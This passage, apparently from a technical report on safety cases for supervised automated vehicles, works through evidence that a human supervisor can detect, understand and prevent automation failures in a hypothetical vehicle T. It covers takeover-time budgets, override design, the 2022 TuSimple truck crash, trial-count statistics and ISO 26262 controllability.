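### Displaying the planned path

A display of what the automation has recognised, and where it plans to go, could correct a supervisor's expectation before the car fails to act. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator, each of whom met six silent failures. The researchers projected one of three displays onto the road view, or none:

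- boxes around the objects that the automation had detected;
- a green line along its planned path;
- both the boxes and the line.

During a failure, the hazard might have no box, or the green line might run straight into it.

Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their own awareness higher than drivers with no display. They also rated it higher than drivers who saw both the boxes and the planned path, possibly because the fuller display was distracting. Showing the path raised trust, with or without the boxes. A company should not count this added trust as a safety benefit. Drivers gave their ratings after events in which the automation had failed, and in the experiment by Victor and colleagues the most trusting drivers were the ones who crashed.

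None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over successfully. Wang and colleagues did find an indirect effect in a statistical model where displays raise awareness and awareness improves takeovers. In that model, displaying the planned path raises awareness, but their direct comparisons found no significant increase. With only 12 drivers per display, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit. The experiment gives a company a reason to test such a display, but not enough evidence to claim that one would work in T.

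More information can also make the supervisor's job harder. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites earlier work in which displaying the predicted paths of other road users increased drivers' mental load.

The steering wheel can also convey the planned path without drawing the supervisor's eyes from the road. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 drivers in a simulator prevent an automated car from steering into motorcyclists. In one version, the driver and the automation steered together, each sensing the other's force through the wheel. In the other, the automation gave up control when the driver pushed hard enough. Drivers reacted faster with shared steering. They liked gentle guidance that matched their intentions,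 but felt less in control when the car resisted them. The researchers describe the results as preliminary.

### After a software change

A software update can make G5.1.5 false. Suppose T's old software always gave way to cyclists joining from a side path, and a new release sometimes does not. A supervisor who has watched T give way a hundred times will expect it to do so again, and this expectation, which was correct under the old software, is now dangerous.

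Release notes help only if the engineers know about the change in the vehicle's behaviour and the supervisor understands it from the notes. The company would have better evidence if it let supervisors experience the new behaviour in a simulator or on a closed track, then tested what they expect the vehicle to do. If the fleet runs two releases at once, the company also has to show that supervisors know which one their vehicle is running.

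### How to measure awareness

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) measures awareness with freeze probes. The experimenter stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions, then compares the answers with what was happening. T's supervisor might have to say where the nearest cyclist is, which mode T is in, and whether T is about to brake. The questions can cover all three levels of awareness, and the supervisor has to answer before the outcome is known.

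Freeze probes depend on memory, and they can prompt supervisors to watch for whatever the experimenter asked about last time. They also can't be used on public roads, so the results come from artificial conditions. If vehicle T brakes correctly in 99 scenes out of 100, a supervisor who always expects it to do so will score 99% but will be wrong in the one scene where it fails. Sn6, the evidence in T's tree from paused simulator runs, therefore needs separate scores for scenes in which the automation is failing.

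Gaze measures do not interrupt the drive. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), for example, divides what a driver can see into areas such as the road, the displays and the driver's other tasks, so an analyst can work out how long the driver looked at each. If a supervisor never looked towards a cyclist, they probably did not know the cyclist was there. But the drivers who hit the garbage bag show that a glance proves little about understanding or projection.

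Performance in staged failures is closest to what the safety case has to show, but it is an ambiguous measure of awareness. A supervisor who brakes for every pedestrian will do well without understanding anything about T. One who crashes may have misjudged the situation, or may have understood it and reacted badly. Three of the drivers who crashed after Volvo's classroom training said they had realised early that they needed to intervene.

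Self-ratings are easy to collect, even after a real shift. Wang and colleagues used a common questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). However, people cannot report what they failed to notice. Drivers also completed the questionnaire after each event, when they knew how it had ended. Higher ratings went with successful takeovers, but a driver who has just avoided a pedestrian has good reason to feel aware. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which also weakens their finding that awareness explains the benefit of the displays.

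Feeling in control can be just as misleading. George and colleagues expected drivers to feel less in control when they reacted slowly, but found that slower reactions went with higher ratings of control. Self-ratings can help a company find a confusing display, but they should not be the main evidence for any part of G5.1.

### Does awareness add anything to performance?

One could argue for leaving awareness out of the argument altogether. Investigators may say that a driver crashed because they had lost awareness when their only evidence of the loss is the crash, which makes the explanation circular. An engineer could similarly argue that the tree for vehicle T should rest on whether supervisors brake in time in staged failures, because what they understand doesn't matter if they do and can't make the test safe if they don't.

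Measuring awareness separately from the outcome keeps the reasoning from being circular. A supervisor can answer a freeze probe correctly and then brake too late, or answer wrongly and brake in time, so evidence can show that a claim about awareness is false. A claim about awareness also helps a company choose a remedy. Many of the drivers who crashed in the experiment by Victor and colleagues were looking at the object, so they needed a different expectation of what the car would do. Better reminders would have been the obvious solution if the drivers had crashed only because they were looking away.

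Awareness also matters because a company can only stage the failures it has thought of. If supervisors brake for a dummy pedestrian because they know how T normally slows down and notice that it hasn't, they also have a good chance of catching a failure to brake for a cyclist. If they have only learned that a dummy on the track signals a staged failure, they may miss the cyclist case, even though their test results look the same.

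The objection does identify one way to count evidence twice. Sn4 and Sn5, the company's evidence for detection and response times, come from staged failures. If the company also infers awareness from those failures, G5.1 has no independent support, so Sn6 has to come from separate measurements. Even then, good answers cannot make up for supervisors who miss too many failures.

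## The claim that the supervisor's action prevents harm

A supervisor can notice that vehicle T is not braking, understand that it won't, and still hit the pedestrian. Goal G5.2 in the tree for T covers the supervisor's action, which has to prevent or reduce the harm without causing comparable harm elsewhere. Four sub-goals support it:

- G5.2.1: A safe action is still possible once the supervisor has recognised the failure.
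- G5.2.2: The supervisor chooses a safe action.
- G5.2.3: The supervisor carries it out in time.
- G5.2.4: The vehicle obeys.

Some of the evidence is already in the tree. The response times that support G4.3 also support G5.2.3, and G2, the claim that braking or steering overrides the automation, supports G5.2.4. G5.2.1 depends partly on the automation and the road, so the supervisor alone cannot guarantee it.

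### The time budget

The supervisor prevents the harm only if

detection + understanding + decision + action + vehicle response < time left

The time left to act runs from the first visible sign of the failure to the last moment when full braking would still work. At 50 km/h, T should start to brake at the 32-metre point, and full braking would still work until the 14-metre point, so a supervisor who waits to see whether T brakes has 1.3 seconds.

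Suppose the supervisor takes 0.4 seconds to notice that T hasn't slowed, 0.2 to realize that it won't, 0.1 to decide to brake and 0.3 to move a foot to the pedal. The brakes take another 0.2 seconds to reach full force. The total of 1.2 seconds just meets the company's limit, but a slightly slower response leads to a collision.

| Time from first sign to full braking | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|
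| 1.2 s | 15.5 m | T stops 1.7 m short |
| 1.5 s | 11.3 m | T hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h |
| 2.0 s | 4.4 m | T hits the pedestrian at about 41 km/h |
| 2.3 s | None | T hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h |

Driving more slowly might seem an easy way to gain time. But a slower car needs less distance to stop, so it normally starts braking later, and the first sign of failure comes later too. If a car travels at speed *v*, normally brakes at *a* and can brake at up to *b*, the time left is

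(*v*/2) × (1/*a* − 1/*b*)

The time available to the supervisor shrinks in proportion to the speed. At 40 km/h, T's supervisor has only 1.1 seconds. If the supervisor took 1.2 seconds, T would stop in time from 50 km/h but would hit the pedestrian at about 17 km/h if it had been travelling at 40 km/h. Context C1 allows any speed up to 50 km/h, so a company that checked the timing only at the top speed would miss this problem.

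Lowering the speed gives the supervisor more time if T still starts braking at the same distance. At 40 km/h, with T braking from 32 metres, the supervisor has 2.1 seconds. The company could also program T to brake earlier and more gently. At 50 km/h and 2 m/s², T would start braking at 48 metres, leaving the supervisor 2.5 seconds.

Another option is to tell supervisors not to wait for T to brake. If they brake as soon as a pedestrian steps off the kerb 60 metres ahead, they have 3.3 seconds. But nobody would then learn whether T can brake for a pedestrian, and nearly every takeover would be unnecessary.

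A rule to intervene at first doubt gives supervisors more time to act but causes some needless takeovers. Suppose a windscreen display outlines the pedestrians T has recognised, and supervisors brake for anyone who still has no outline at 45 metres, which leaves them 2.2 seconds. If T is slow to outline 2% of the pedestrians it would have braked for, the rule causes about 20 needless takeovers in every 1,000 crossings.

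The braking in those takeovers can at least be gentle. A supervisor who starts braking one second after the 45-metre point must brake at about 3.1 m/s² to stop in time, which is close to T's normal braking. With the same delay after the 32-metre point, the supervisor must brake at 5.3 m/s².

### How quickly people take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The studies measured the time from a takeover request or a critical event to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

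The averages were lower under conditions closer to those in T: 2.14 seconds with Level 2 automation, 2.25 in urgent situations and 2.40 without a takeover request. Even so, a supervisor who took 2.25 seconds from the 32-metre point would first touch the brake about a metre from the pedestrian. The comparison is a little unfair, because T's supervisor could have been watching the pedestrian for 2 seconds before that point.

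People also don't always respond as fast as they can. When drivers had more time, they took an average of 1.35 seconds longer, perhaps because they checked the mirrors or adjusted their seat first. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after an average of 0.87 seconds. A response within 1.2 seconds is therefore possible when the signal is obvious and the driver knows what to do, but a car's failure to slow down is a much weaker signal.

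Regaining stable control takes much longer than reacting. Hawkins and colleagues say it takes about 35 seconds to stabilise an automated car, a figure they take from *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014). That study analysed 37 drivers on a simulated motorway, where the automation switched off after six minutes or when the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. Drivers made few steering corrections for about 10 seconds, then exaggerated ones, and their steering settled after 35 to 40 seconds. They had better control when they could predict the switch-off.

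The experiment shows that a takeover can remain risky well after the first response. T's supervisor might brake in time and then steer badly for the next half minute. G4.3 would not reveal this because it covers only the initial response. The experiment doesn't show that people need 35 seconds to brake for a pedestrian, since its drivers were resuming ordinary motorway driving.

Data from real roads also show that danger can continue after the driver acts. Wang and Zhou examined Level 2 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. The car took a median of 2.1 seconds to stop closing the gap or regain its earlier safety margin. They estimate that about a quarter of these conflicts lasted longer than five seconds.

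Their data also cast doubt on how hard T's supervisor would brake. In takeovers where the car was closing rapidly, the median peak deceleration was 3.3 m/s², and only 17% of drivers exceeded 5 m/s². Many of them may not have needed to brake harder. But assumption A2 is only that the road and tyres allow 7 m/s², and the tree contains no evidence that supervisors press the pedal hard enough to reach it. If they reach only 5 m/s², they have as little time as on a wet road. Braking force should therefore be measured as well as response time in the emergency manoeuvres behind Sn7.

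A fast takeover is not necessarily safe. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher acceleration, more variable lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Dangerous situations both demand fast reactions and produce more crashes, so this association does not mean that reacting quickly causes crashes.

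The two meta-analyses also disagree. Zhang and colleagues found faster takeovers in urgent situations and slower ones when drivers had to consider other traffic, while the later review found slower takeovers after urgent requests and faster ones in heavy traffic. A company therefore can't simply cite a number from this literature as evidence for G5.2.3.

### From ordinary drivers to trained supervisors

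T's supervisors have advantages over the people in most of these experiments. Zhang and colleagues included only studies in which drivers had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals, but a supervisor can keep hands and feet ready. Supervisors should also have no other task. Holding a device added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time, which would use up all the time T's supervisor has.

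Zhang and colleagues' statistical model predicts an average takeover time of about 1.8 seconds for an urgent event with Level 2 automation, no takeover request, no visual side task and no other traffic to consider.

Drivers improved with practice, taking over about a second faster the second time. In *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, Ansar and Farooq (2024) also found that experience of takeovers and familiarity with automated vehicles reduced the risk of a slow, unsafe response.

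But subtracting one second from the published averages would count some of the benefit of practice twice. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people drove under several conditions, so the averages already include takeovers by people who had some practice. Participants also usually make their second takeover soon after their first, whereas T's supervisors may go two months without a dangerous failure.

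Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds, which may be closer to that of T's supervisors. They used 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, whose individual averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The drivers were probably test drivers. The average includes only completed takeovers, so it leaves out any failure that the driver never responded to. Zhang and colleagues note the same problem in the experiments.

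A safety case also depends more on the slowest responses than on the average. Suppose T's supervisors take 0.9 seconds on average to reach full braking, with a standard deviation of 0.25 seconds. Response times usually have a long tail of slow responses, which a log-normal distribution can represent. Under that distribution, about 12% of responses exceed the 1.2-second limit, but T's latest release can tolerate only 1 missed failure in 100. With the same relative spread, supervisors would have to average 0.66 seconds for only 1% of responses to be late.

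Few people could do that reliably, even with excellent training. Giving supervisors more time is better, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that engineers work on this rather than on shortening takeover times. If T's supervisors responded just as quickly to a missing outline at 45 metres, fewer than 1 in 1,000 would be too late.

When the automation can predict that it will need help, it can give much more warning. Bloomfield and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers can take over comfortably with 8 to 10 seconds. At 50 km/h, T would have to send its request at least 111 metres in advance. But Liang and colleagues warn that drivers may treat a request that comes too early as a false alarm and ignore it.

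### Interventions that cause harm

Supervisors can cause harm by choosing the wrong action, by overreacting, or by taking control when the automation was right. A company can reduce wrong choices by giving supervisors fewer options in an emergency.

On route R, for example, the rule could be to brake without changing lanes. T takes 0.9 seconds to move 2 metres sideways at 5 m/s², and travels about 12 metres forward in that time. Stopping takes 14 metres, so swerving gives the supervisor only an extra tenth of a second and may endanger a cyclist in the next lane. Swerving helps more at higher speeds, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. A company would then have to train supervisors to check the next lane before they need it.

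Time pressure makes overreaction more likely. Liang and colleagues report that short time budgets can lead to fast responses but poor control. A supervisor who swerved violently could pass a test that scores only whether they avoided the dummy pedestrian. The track tests for Sn7 should therefore include traffic beside and behind T, and continue long enough to show whether the supervisor regains steady control.

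Needless interventions are harder to judge, because the rule that causes them may also prevent collisions. Suppose T fails to brake for 1 crossing pedestrian in 1,000. With the response times above, supervisors who wait until the 32-metre point would be too late in about 1 in 15 of those failures, so T would hit a pedestrian about once in 15,000 crossings. Braking for anyone who still has no outline at 45 metres would prevent nearly all of these collisions, but would cause about 300 needless takeovers in the same number of crossings. The rule reduces total harm if fewer than 1 in 300 needless takeovers causes an equally serious accident. Gentle braking should usually meet that condition, but emergency braking in dense traffic might not.

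The calculation doesn't apply to a supervisor who accelerates while T is correctly braking, because even one such mistake may be fatal. A company could make this mistake less likely by requiring a firmer press on the accelerator to cancel braking, but that would also make it harder for a supervisor to override a false emergency stop. The company could instead display what T is braking for.

Supervisors also need to know whether they or the automation has control after they act. According to Wang and Zhou, braking commonly switches off the speed assistance, while pressing the accelerator overrides it temporarily in some production cars and ends it in others. A supervisor who moves between cars could press the accelerator, believe they have taken over completely, and be surprised when the automation resumes.

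In 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, drivers began to act before the assistance switched off. The median overlap was 0.08 seconds, or about a metre of travel at 50 km/h. This is harmless if the automation gives way smoothly, but could be dangerous if it steers against the driver.

### Evidence that the vehicle obeys

To show that T obeys the supervisor, the company can divide G2 into two smaller claims:

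- G2.1: The brake pedal, steering wheel and stop button each take control from the automation within a stated time.
- G2.2: No single fault in the automation can prevent them from doing so.

Ordinary track tests can support G2.1. Engineers operate each control at different speeds and in each mode, and measure how long the automation takes to release control. They should include light and clumsy inputs, because a startled supervisor may not press the pedal the way an engineer does. They also need to check which systems still work after the stop button is pressed, because a button that disconnects the automation but also disables the power steering could increase the danger.

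G2.2 is harder to support because the supervisor needs the override most when something else has gone wrong. Suppose the computer that drives T also reads the brake pedal and determines whether to release control. If its software freezes, T may fail to brake for a pedestrian and also fail to respond to the supervisor. In a safer design, the pedal operates the brakes directly, and a separate circuit disconnects the automation from the accelerator and steering.

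Separate controls can fail for the same reason. Suppose the pedal and the stop button each fail to disconnect the automation once in 1,000 attempts. If those failures are independent, both fail once in a million attempts. But if both controls send their signals through a component that fails once in 10,000 attempts, they are about 100 times as likely to fail together. The fault tree in Sn2 should show any shared components of this kind.

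Fault-injection tests check whether the design works as intended. Engineers deliberately create a fault while the automation is driving on a test rig or closed track, then try to take control. For T, the tests could include these:

| Control | Fault | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Brake pedal | The computer freezes while commanding full acceleration | The pedal cuts the power and applies full braking |
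| Steering wheel | The steering motor receives a constant full-left command | Every supervisor can overpower the motor until it lets go |
| Stop button | The computer never receives the button's signal | A separate circuit disconnects the automation |
| Any control | The computer restarts just after a takeover | The automation stays off until the supervisor engages it again |

The required results need time limits, since an override that takes two seconds to work is useless when the supervisor has only 1.3 seconds. The time budget should also use the slowest vehicle response measured in these tests. If a fault delays the release by 0.3 seconds, the supervisor has to respond 0.3 seconds sooner.

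### The TuSimple truck crash

On 6 April 2022, a truck using TuSimple's automation veered left on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, and hit a concrete barrier. A supervisor and an engineer were in the cab. The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022) reports that, according to an internal company document, someone had engaged the automation without rebooting it properly. The automation then carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old. At 65 mph, a truck travels about 2.7 miles in that time.

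TuSimple blamed the April crash on human error. In a statement published by CDLLife, it said two operators had re-engaged the automation without completing all the necessary steps, and it described the result as a minor scrape. According to KGUN 9's *TuSimple reports April crash to NHTSA*, the company said its technology was not to blame. TuSimple grounded its fleet after the crash and changed the system so that nobody could engage it unless it was fully functional.

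Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, including Koopman, told The Wall Street Journal that blaming the crash entirely on human error was misleading, because the automation had turned the wheel. They said the system should not have let anyone engage it in that state, obeyed a command even a few hundredths of a second old, or turned so sharply at 65 mph. Their criticism is persuasive, because people sometimes skip steps, and TuSimple's own change shows that engineers could stop this mistake from putting a faulty system in control.

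Heavy Duty Trucking, citing TuSimple's report, says the supervisor took control of the steering only after the truck had touched the barrier, so the evidence does not show that the truck ignored the supervisor. The Wall Street Journal reports that other supervisors had complained that turning the wheel did not always shut off the automation. People familiar with the matter said managers dismissed these complaints. A company spokesman replied that TuSimple reviews the concerns its employees raise. If the complaints were accurate, the company had evidence against a claim like G2.1 before any failed override had caused a crash.

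TTNews' *TuSimple Cleared by FMCSA Over 2022 Arizona Incident* reports that TuSimple later said the federal truck safety regulator had cleared it without penalties. This does not resolve the researchers' engineering criticisms, because a company can avoid a penalty even if it lacked a useful safeguard.

In this crash, control passed unsafely from the people to the automation. Hawkins and colleagues list resuming autonomous operation within the intended conditions as a normal transition that "should be safe". TuSimple's truck shows why a safety case needs evidence for this transition too. The tree for T therefore needs another goal:

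- G2.3: The automation takes control only when the supervisor requests it and the system is ready to drive safely.

To test G2.3, engineers can skip start-up steps, leave old commands in memory and disconnect sensors, then check that T refuses to engage. They should also limit how sharply T can steer if those checks fail. At a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², T moves 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds, which is far enough to enter the next lane. With a limit of 1 m/s², the same movement takes 1.9 seconds, which gives the supervisor a better chance of stopping it.

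## How strongly the evidence can support a reliability figure

Vehicle T's latest release fails dangerously once every 10,000 miles, and the company accepts no more than one unmitigated failure per million miles. The company therefore has to claim in its safety case that supervisors mitigate at least 99% of these failures. Testing this claim by staging failures and counting the misses takes far more trials than most companies run.

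### What a run of successes proves

Suppose supervisors face *n* staged failures and miss none of them. If the trials are independent and each has the same miss probability *q*, the chance of this result is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Supervisors who miss 1 failure in 8, for example, still have a 7% chance of getting through 20 trials without a miss. The 95% upper limit on the miss probability is the value of *q* that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

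(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials without a miss | 95% upper limit on the miss probability |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

When supervisors complete a series of trials without a miss, the 95% upper confidence limit on their miss rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. T's supervisors would need 299 trials without a miss to support the 99% claim at that confidence level. A late or badly chosen response counts as a miss.

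Even excellent supervisors can fail this test. If they miss only 1 failure in 1,000, a tenth of the rate T allows, they still have a 26% chance of missing at least one of the 299. The company could allow for one miss by planning 473 trials instead. It has to decide this beforehand, because adding trials after every disappointing result would give it extra chances to pass by luck.

*How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces* (2021), by researchers at BMW, applies the same calculation to a weaker claim, that 85% of drivers can cope. This requires 19 participants if nobody fails, 30 if one fails and 40 if two fail. The researchers recommend 59, which allows four failures. They consider user studies with more than 100 people impossible to conduct and suggest expert assessment for stronger claims. Experts may well find flaws that a small trial would miss,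 but their opinion does not replace the observations that a stronger claim needs.

Repeated trials with the same supervisors give weaker evidence than the same number of trials with different supervisors. Suppose the company picks 30 supervisors at random from a large pool and gives each of them ten trials. If 2% of the pool miss half of all failures and the rest miss none, the average miss probability is 1%. The 300 trials have a 55% chance of producing no misses, compared with 5% if each trial used a different, randomly chosen supervisor, because a group of 30 often includes none of the poor supervisors.

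*Framework for Testing Human Factors and Type Approval* (Westerhuis, Stuiver and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the scientific convention of 5% may be too lenient for deciding which systems to allow on the road, and that 1% or even 0.1% might be better. For T, this would raise the number of clean trials required from 299 to 459 at 1%, or 688 at 0.1%.

The company also has to define a miss before it starts counting. *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving* (Naujoks, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2018) describes a ten-point scale for rating videos of takeovers. A perfect takeover scores 1, driving errors score 4 to 6, and endangering someone scores 7 to 9. A collision, leaving the road or losing control scores 10. Raters give a poor score even when the driver could not have done better, because they are judging the driver, the automation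 and the situation together. This suits G3, the goal that the supervisor prevents harm in time, because a failure the supervisor could not have caught can still hurt a pedestrian. But a company that counts only 10s as misses will report a better figure than one that also counts near-crashes.

A reviewer can therefore learn very little from a bare "99%". Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) make this point about backup systems in driverless vehicles in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*. They want engineers to report the lower confidence limit on the success rate, together with the driving conditions, the type of fault, the definition of failure and the sample size. The same details would let a reviewer see that T's figure came from, say, failures to brake for pedestrians on a dry road in daylight.

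Engineers can learn more from each trial by recording how much margin was left and fitting a statistical model to the results. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* did this for 28 kinds of steering failure. In simulations with the model, the chance that a driver would leave the road before taking over was about 1 in 100 or more. Such a model needs fewer trials than a simple count, but its estimate for the slowest responses, for which there is the least data, depends on an assumption about their distribution.

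### Controllability in ISO 26262

Carmakers already give drivers numerical credit for preventing accidents. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by its severity, how often the relevant driving situation occurs, and its controllability, which is the driver's ability to avoid harm by reacting in time.

| Class | Meaning | Share of drivers who can avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No figure |
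| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | From 90% to just under 99% |
| C3 | Difficult or impossible to control | Less than 90% |

The rating affects how carefully engineers have to build the electronics. A potentially fatal hazard in an everyday driving situation requires the strictest safety level, D, if it is rated C3. The requirement drops to level C if engineers can justify a rating of C2, and to level B if they can justify C1.

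A European code of practice for driver assistance, first published in 2006, describes a test for C2 in which all 20 of 20 participants must cope. By the formula above, this supports a figure of about 86%, which the code rounds down to 85%. ISO 26262 accepts the result as evidence for C2, even though the class begins at 90%. Demonstrating 90% would take 29 clean trials, and demonstrating C1 would take 299. In a post about the code, *ADAS Code of Practice* (2018), Koopman remarks that the safety argument for driver assistance is typically that the driver is responsible for safety.

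The code's successor, from the carmakers' research association EUCAR (2022), covers cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. It lets developers sign off controllability using customer trials, expert assessments, or both. It also has them check after launch whether drivers are misusing the system or losing their driving skills, which a single trial cannot reveal.

The objection by Monkhouse and colleagues to the driver model in ISO 26262 applies to all of these classes. The model assumes a driver who is already in control, which they trace to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic's requirement that every moving vehicle have a driver who can control it at all times. A supervisor is not already in control, so a C2 rating from tests of ordinary driving does not apply to supervisors.

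*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* shows how large the difference can be. When a simulated Level 2 car reached its limit in a bend, none of the 32 drivers stayed in their lane. Applying the formula to successes instead of misses gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 9% on the share of such drivers who could have stayed in their lane. In a second scenario, the car braked for no reason, and 25 of the 32 could not override it with the accelerator, although half had received the kind of information found in a car's manual.

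*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) concludes that hazards will generally belong in C3 from Level 3 upwards, because the person in the car may be unable to drive. That reason does not apply to T's supervisor, who is a trained driver in the driver's seat, but C3 is still a sensible starting point for T. The company should then claim further credit only if it has evidence about supervisors to support it.

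### Estimates from other industries

Nuclear and chemical plants also depend on people to act in emergencies that are too rare for anyone to count successes. Engineers there estimate the chance of an error instead, a practice called human reliability analysis. In HEART, a method from the 1980s, the analyst chooses the closest of several generic tasks, each with its own error probability. The analyst then multiplies this probability by a factor for every condition that makes errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum effect, and the analyst judges what proportion of it applies:

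factor = (maximum effect − 1) × proportion + 1

The closest task type for T's supervisor might be a routine, highly practised and rapid task, which has an error probability of 2%. Shortage of time can multiply that probability by up to 11, and a faint signal can multiply it by up to 10. If the analyst judges that 20% of the first effect and 10% of the second apply, the factors are 3 and 1.9, and the error probability is 11%. A more optimistic analyst who chose 5% and 2% would get 3.5%. Neither figure supports T's claim, and the threefold difference between them comes entirely from the analysts' judgement.

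HEART also seems to understate the effect of boredom. It raises the error probability by only a tenth for the first half hour of inactivity, so 2% would become 2.2%. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton measured a much steeper decline in detection over 40 minutes. HEART is more useful for showing which conditions the company should improve than for producing a number for the safety case.

The process industries limit how reliable a plant can claim its operators are. Under IEC 61511, their main functional safety standard, a plant can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from its ordinary control system, including an alarm from that system and the operator's response to it. In effect, this assumes that the response fails at least 1 time in 10. EEMUA 191, a widely used guide to alarm systems, allows stronger claims if the alarm equipment meets a safety standard, but advises against claiming an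 error probability below 1 in 100 for any operator action.

T's claim is exactly at that outer limit. But a plant operator has an alarm and usually several minutes to respond, while T's supervisor may have no alarm and only 1.3 seconds. The supervisor's task is easier in one respect, because every driver practises braking for a pedestrian, whereas a plant operator often has to diagnose an unfamiliar fault. Still, a company that claims higher reliability for its supervisors than a chemical plant may claim for its operators should have direct evidence.

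### Why trial results may not carry over

T's supervisors meet a dangerous failure about once every two months of full-time work. Staging 299 failures at that rate would take one supervisor 50 years, or 50 supervisors a year. Companies therefore stage failures much closer together, and participants soon learn to expect them. If only the first failure surprises each person, a company with 30 supervisors gets 30 realistic trials. Even if nobody misses, the upper limit on the probability of a miss is 9.5%.

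Staged failures also tend to be simpler than real ones. An engineer might make T ignore a dummy pedestrian on an empty track, so that the failure has a clear beginning and an obvious remedy. On the road, T might slow down for a pedestrian, but not quite enough, while a van follows close behind. Replaying real failures in a simulator makes the trials more realistic, but most of the failures a company has on record are ones its supervisors caught.

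Westerhuis and colleagues point out that a trial with less skilled drivers could give different results from one with average drivers, and that people tend to forget a system's limitations as they become confident using it. T's trials should therefore include both recent trainees and supervisors who have just spent months on quiet shifts.

Some biases make supervisors look worse than they are. In a fixed simulator, for example, they cannot feel the car fail to slow down, and the pedals may be unfamiliar. A company cannot assume that these biases will cancel out the ones that make supervisors look better, so it needs to check its reliability claim against what happens on the road.

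### Checking the claim in use

A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to a particular claim, and it casts doubt on that claim if it crosses a set threshold. Collisions are a poor indicator for T because they are rare. If the fleet drives 100,000 miles a month, it has about 120 dangerous failures a year, and supervisors who meet the 99% target miss about one of them. If they actually miss 3%, they would miss between three and four a year on average, but in one year out of eight they would still miss no more than one.

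Late takeovers give an earlier warning. Under the spread of response times assumed earlier for T's supervisors, a team that exceeds the 1.2-second limit in 1% of failures should take longer than 1.0 seconds in about 5% of them, or six times a year. A team that exceeds the limit in 3% of failures should take longer than 1.0 seconds in about 11%, or nearly 14 times a year. If the company reviewed its claim whenever it recorded more than ten such takeovers in a year, it would detect the weaker team about 80% of the time and raise a false alarm about the stronger one about 3% of the time.

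A supervisor who is asleep makes no late takeovers, so the company also has to look for failures that nobody responded to. Engineers can search the driving logs for places where T passed close to a pedestrian and neither braked nor was taken over. They can also run newer software on the logs and examine cases where it would have braked but T did not.

Crossing the threshold is strong evidence that something is wrong, but staying below it proves less. If supervisors missed none of 120 failures in a year, the upper limit on their miss rate would still be 2.5%, even if the company were certain it had found every failure. That limit is too high to establish the 99% claim, although the evidence would come from real, unannounced failures.

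### Recording reasons for doubt

GSN lets an author separate the argument that T is safe from the argument that its evidence is trustworthy by marking part of the diagram with a small black square, called an assurance claim point. Hawkins and colleagues use these points to show where a safety case needs further argument and evidence to justify confidence in the marked element. A square on the link between G4.2 and Sn4, the detection rates in staged failures, would lead to an argument about whether the failures surprised the supervisors and resembled real ones. A square on C3 would lead to an argument that the list of dangerous failures is complete.

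A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt a claim or the evidence for it. If a supervisor misses a failure in a trial, that is a reason to doubt the claim that supervisors detect failures. The trial itself is open to doubt if participants were warned in advance. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, describes defeaters as part of Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases, and treats openness to error as a strength of a safety case.

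The table gives one defeater for each sub-goal in T's tree.

| Goal | Reason to doubt it | Evidence that could settle the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| G2: the override works | The tests predate the current release | Repeat tests on every release |
| G4.1: watches the road | Cameras lose track of the eyes in low sun | Share of driving time with usable recordings |
| G4.2: notices the failure | Participants expected failures | Results from first surprises; missed failures found in logs |
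| G4.3: responds in time | No trial took place late in a shift | Late takeovers, by hour of the shift |
| G5.1: understands the situation | Earlier questions taught supervisors what to watch | New questions for supervisors without previous tests |
| G5.2: prevents harm | The test track had no traffic behind T | Near-crashes after takeovers on the road |
| G5.3: keeps the skills | Supervisors practised just before each repeat test | Unannounced repeat tests |
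| G6.1: failures leave enough time | C3 omits some kinds of failure | Failures on the road that are not in C3 |
| G6.2: failures keep supervisors attentive | Failures now come two months apart | Gaze recordings, by time since the last failure |
| G6.3: T rarely endangers pedestrians | Dummies move more predictably than people | Close passes in the driving logs |
| G6.4: no badly handled failure is more common | Some kinds are too rare to compare | The same large set of logs, run through both releases |

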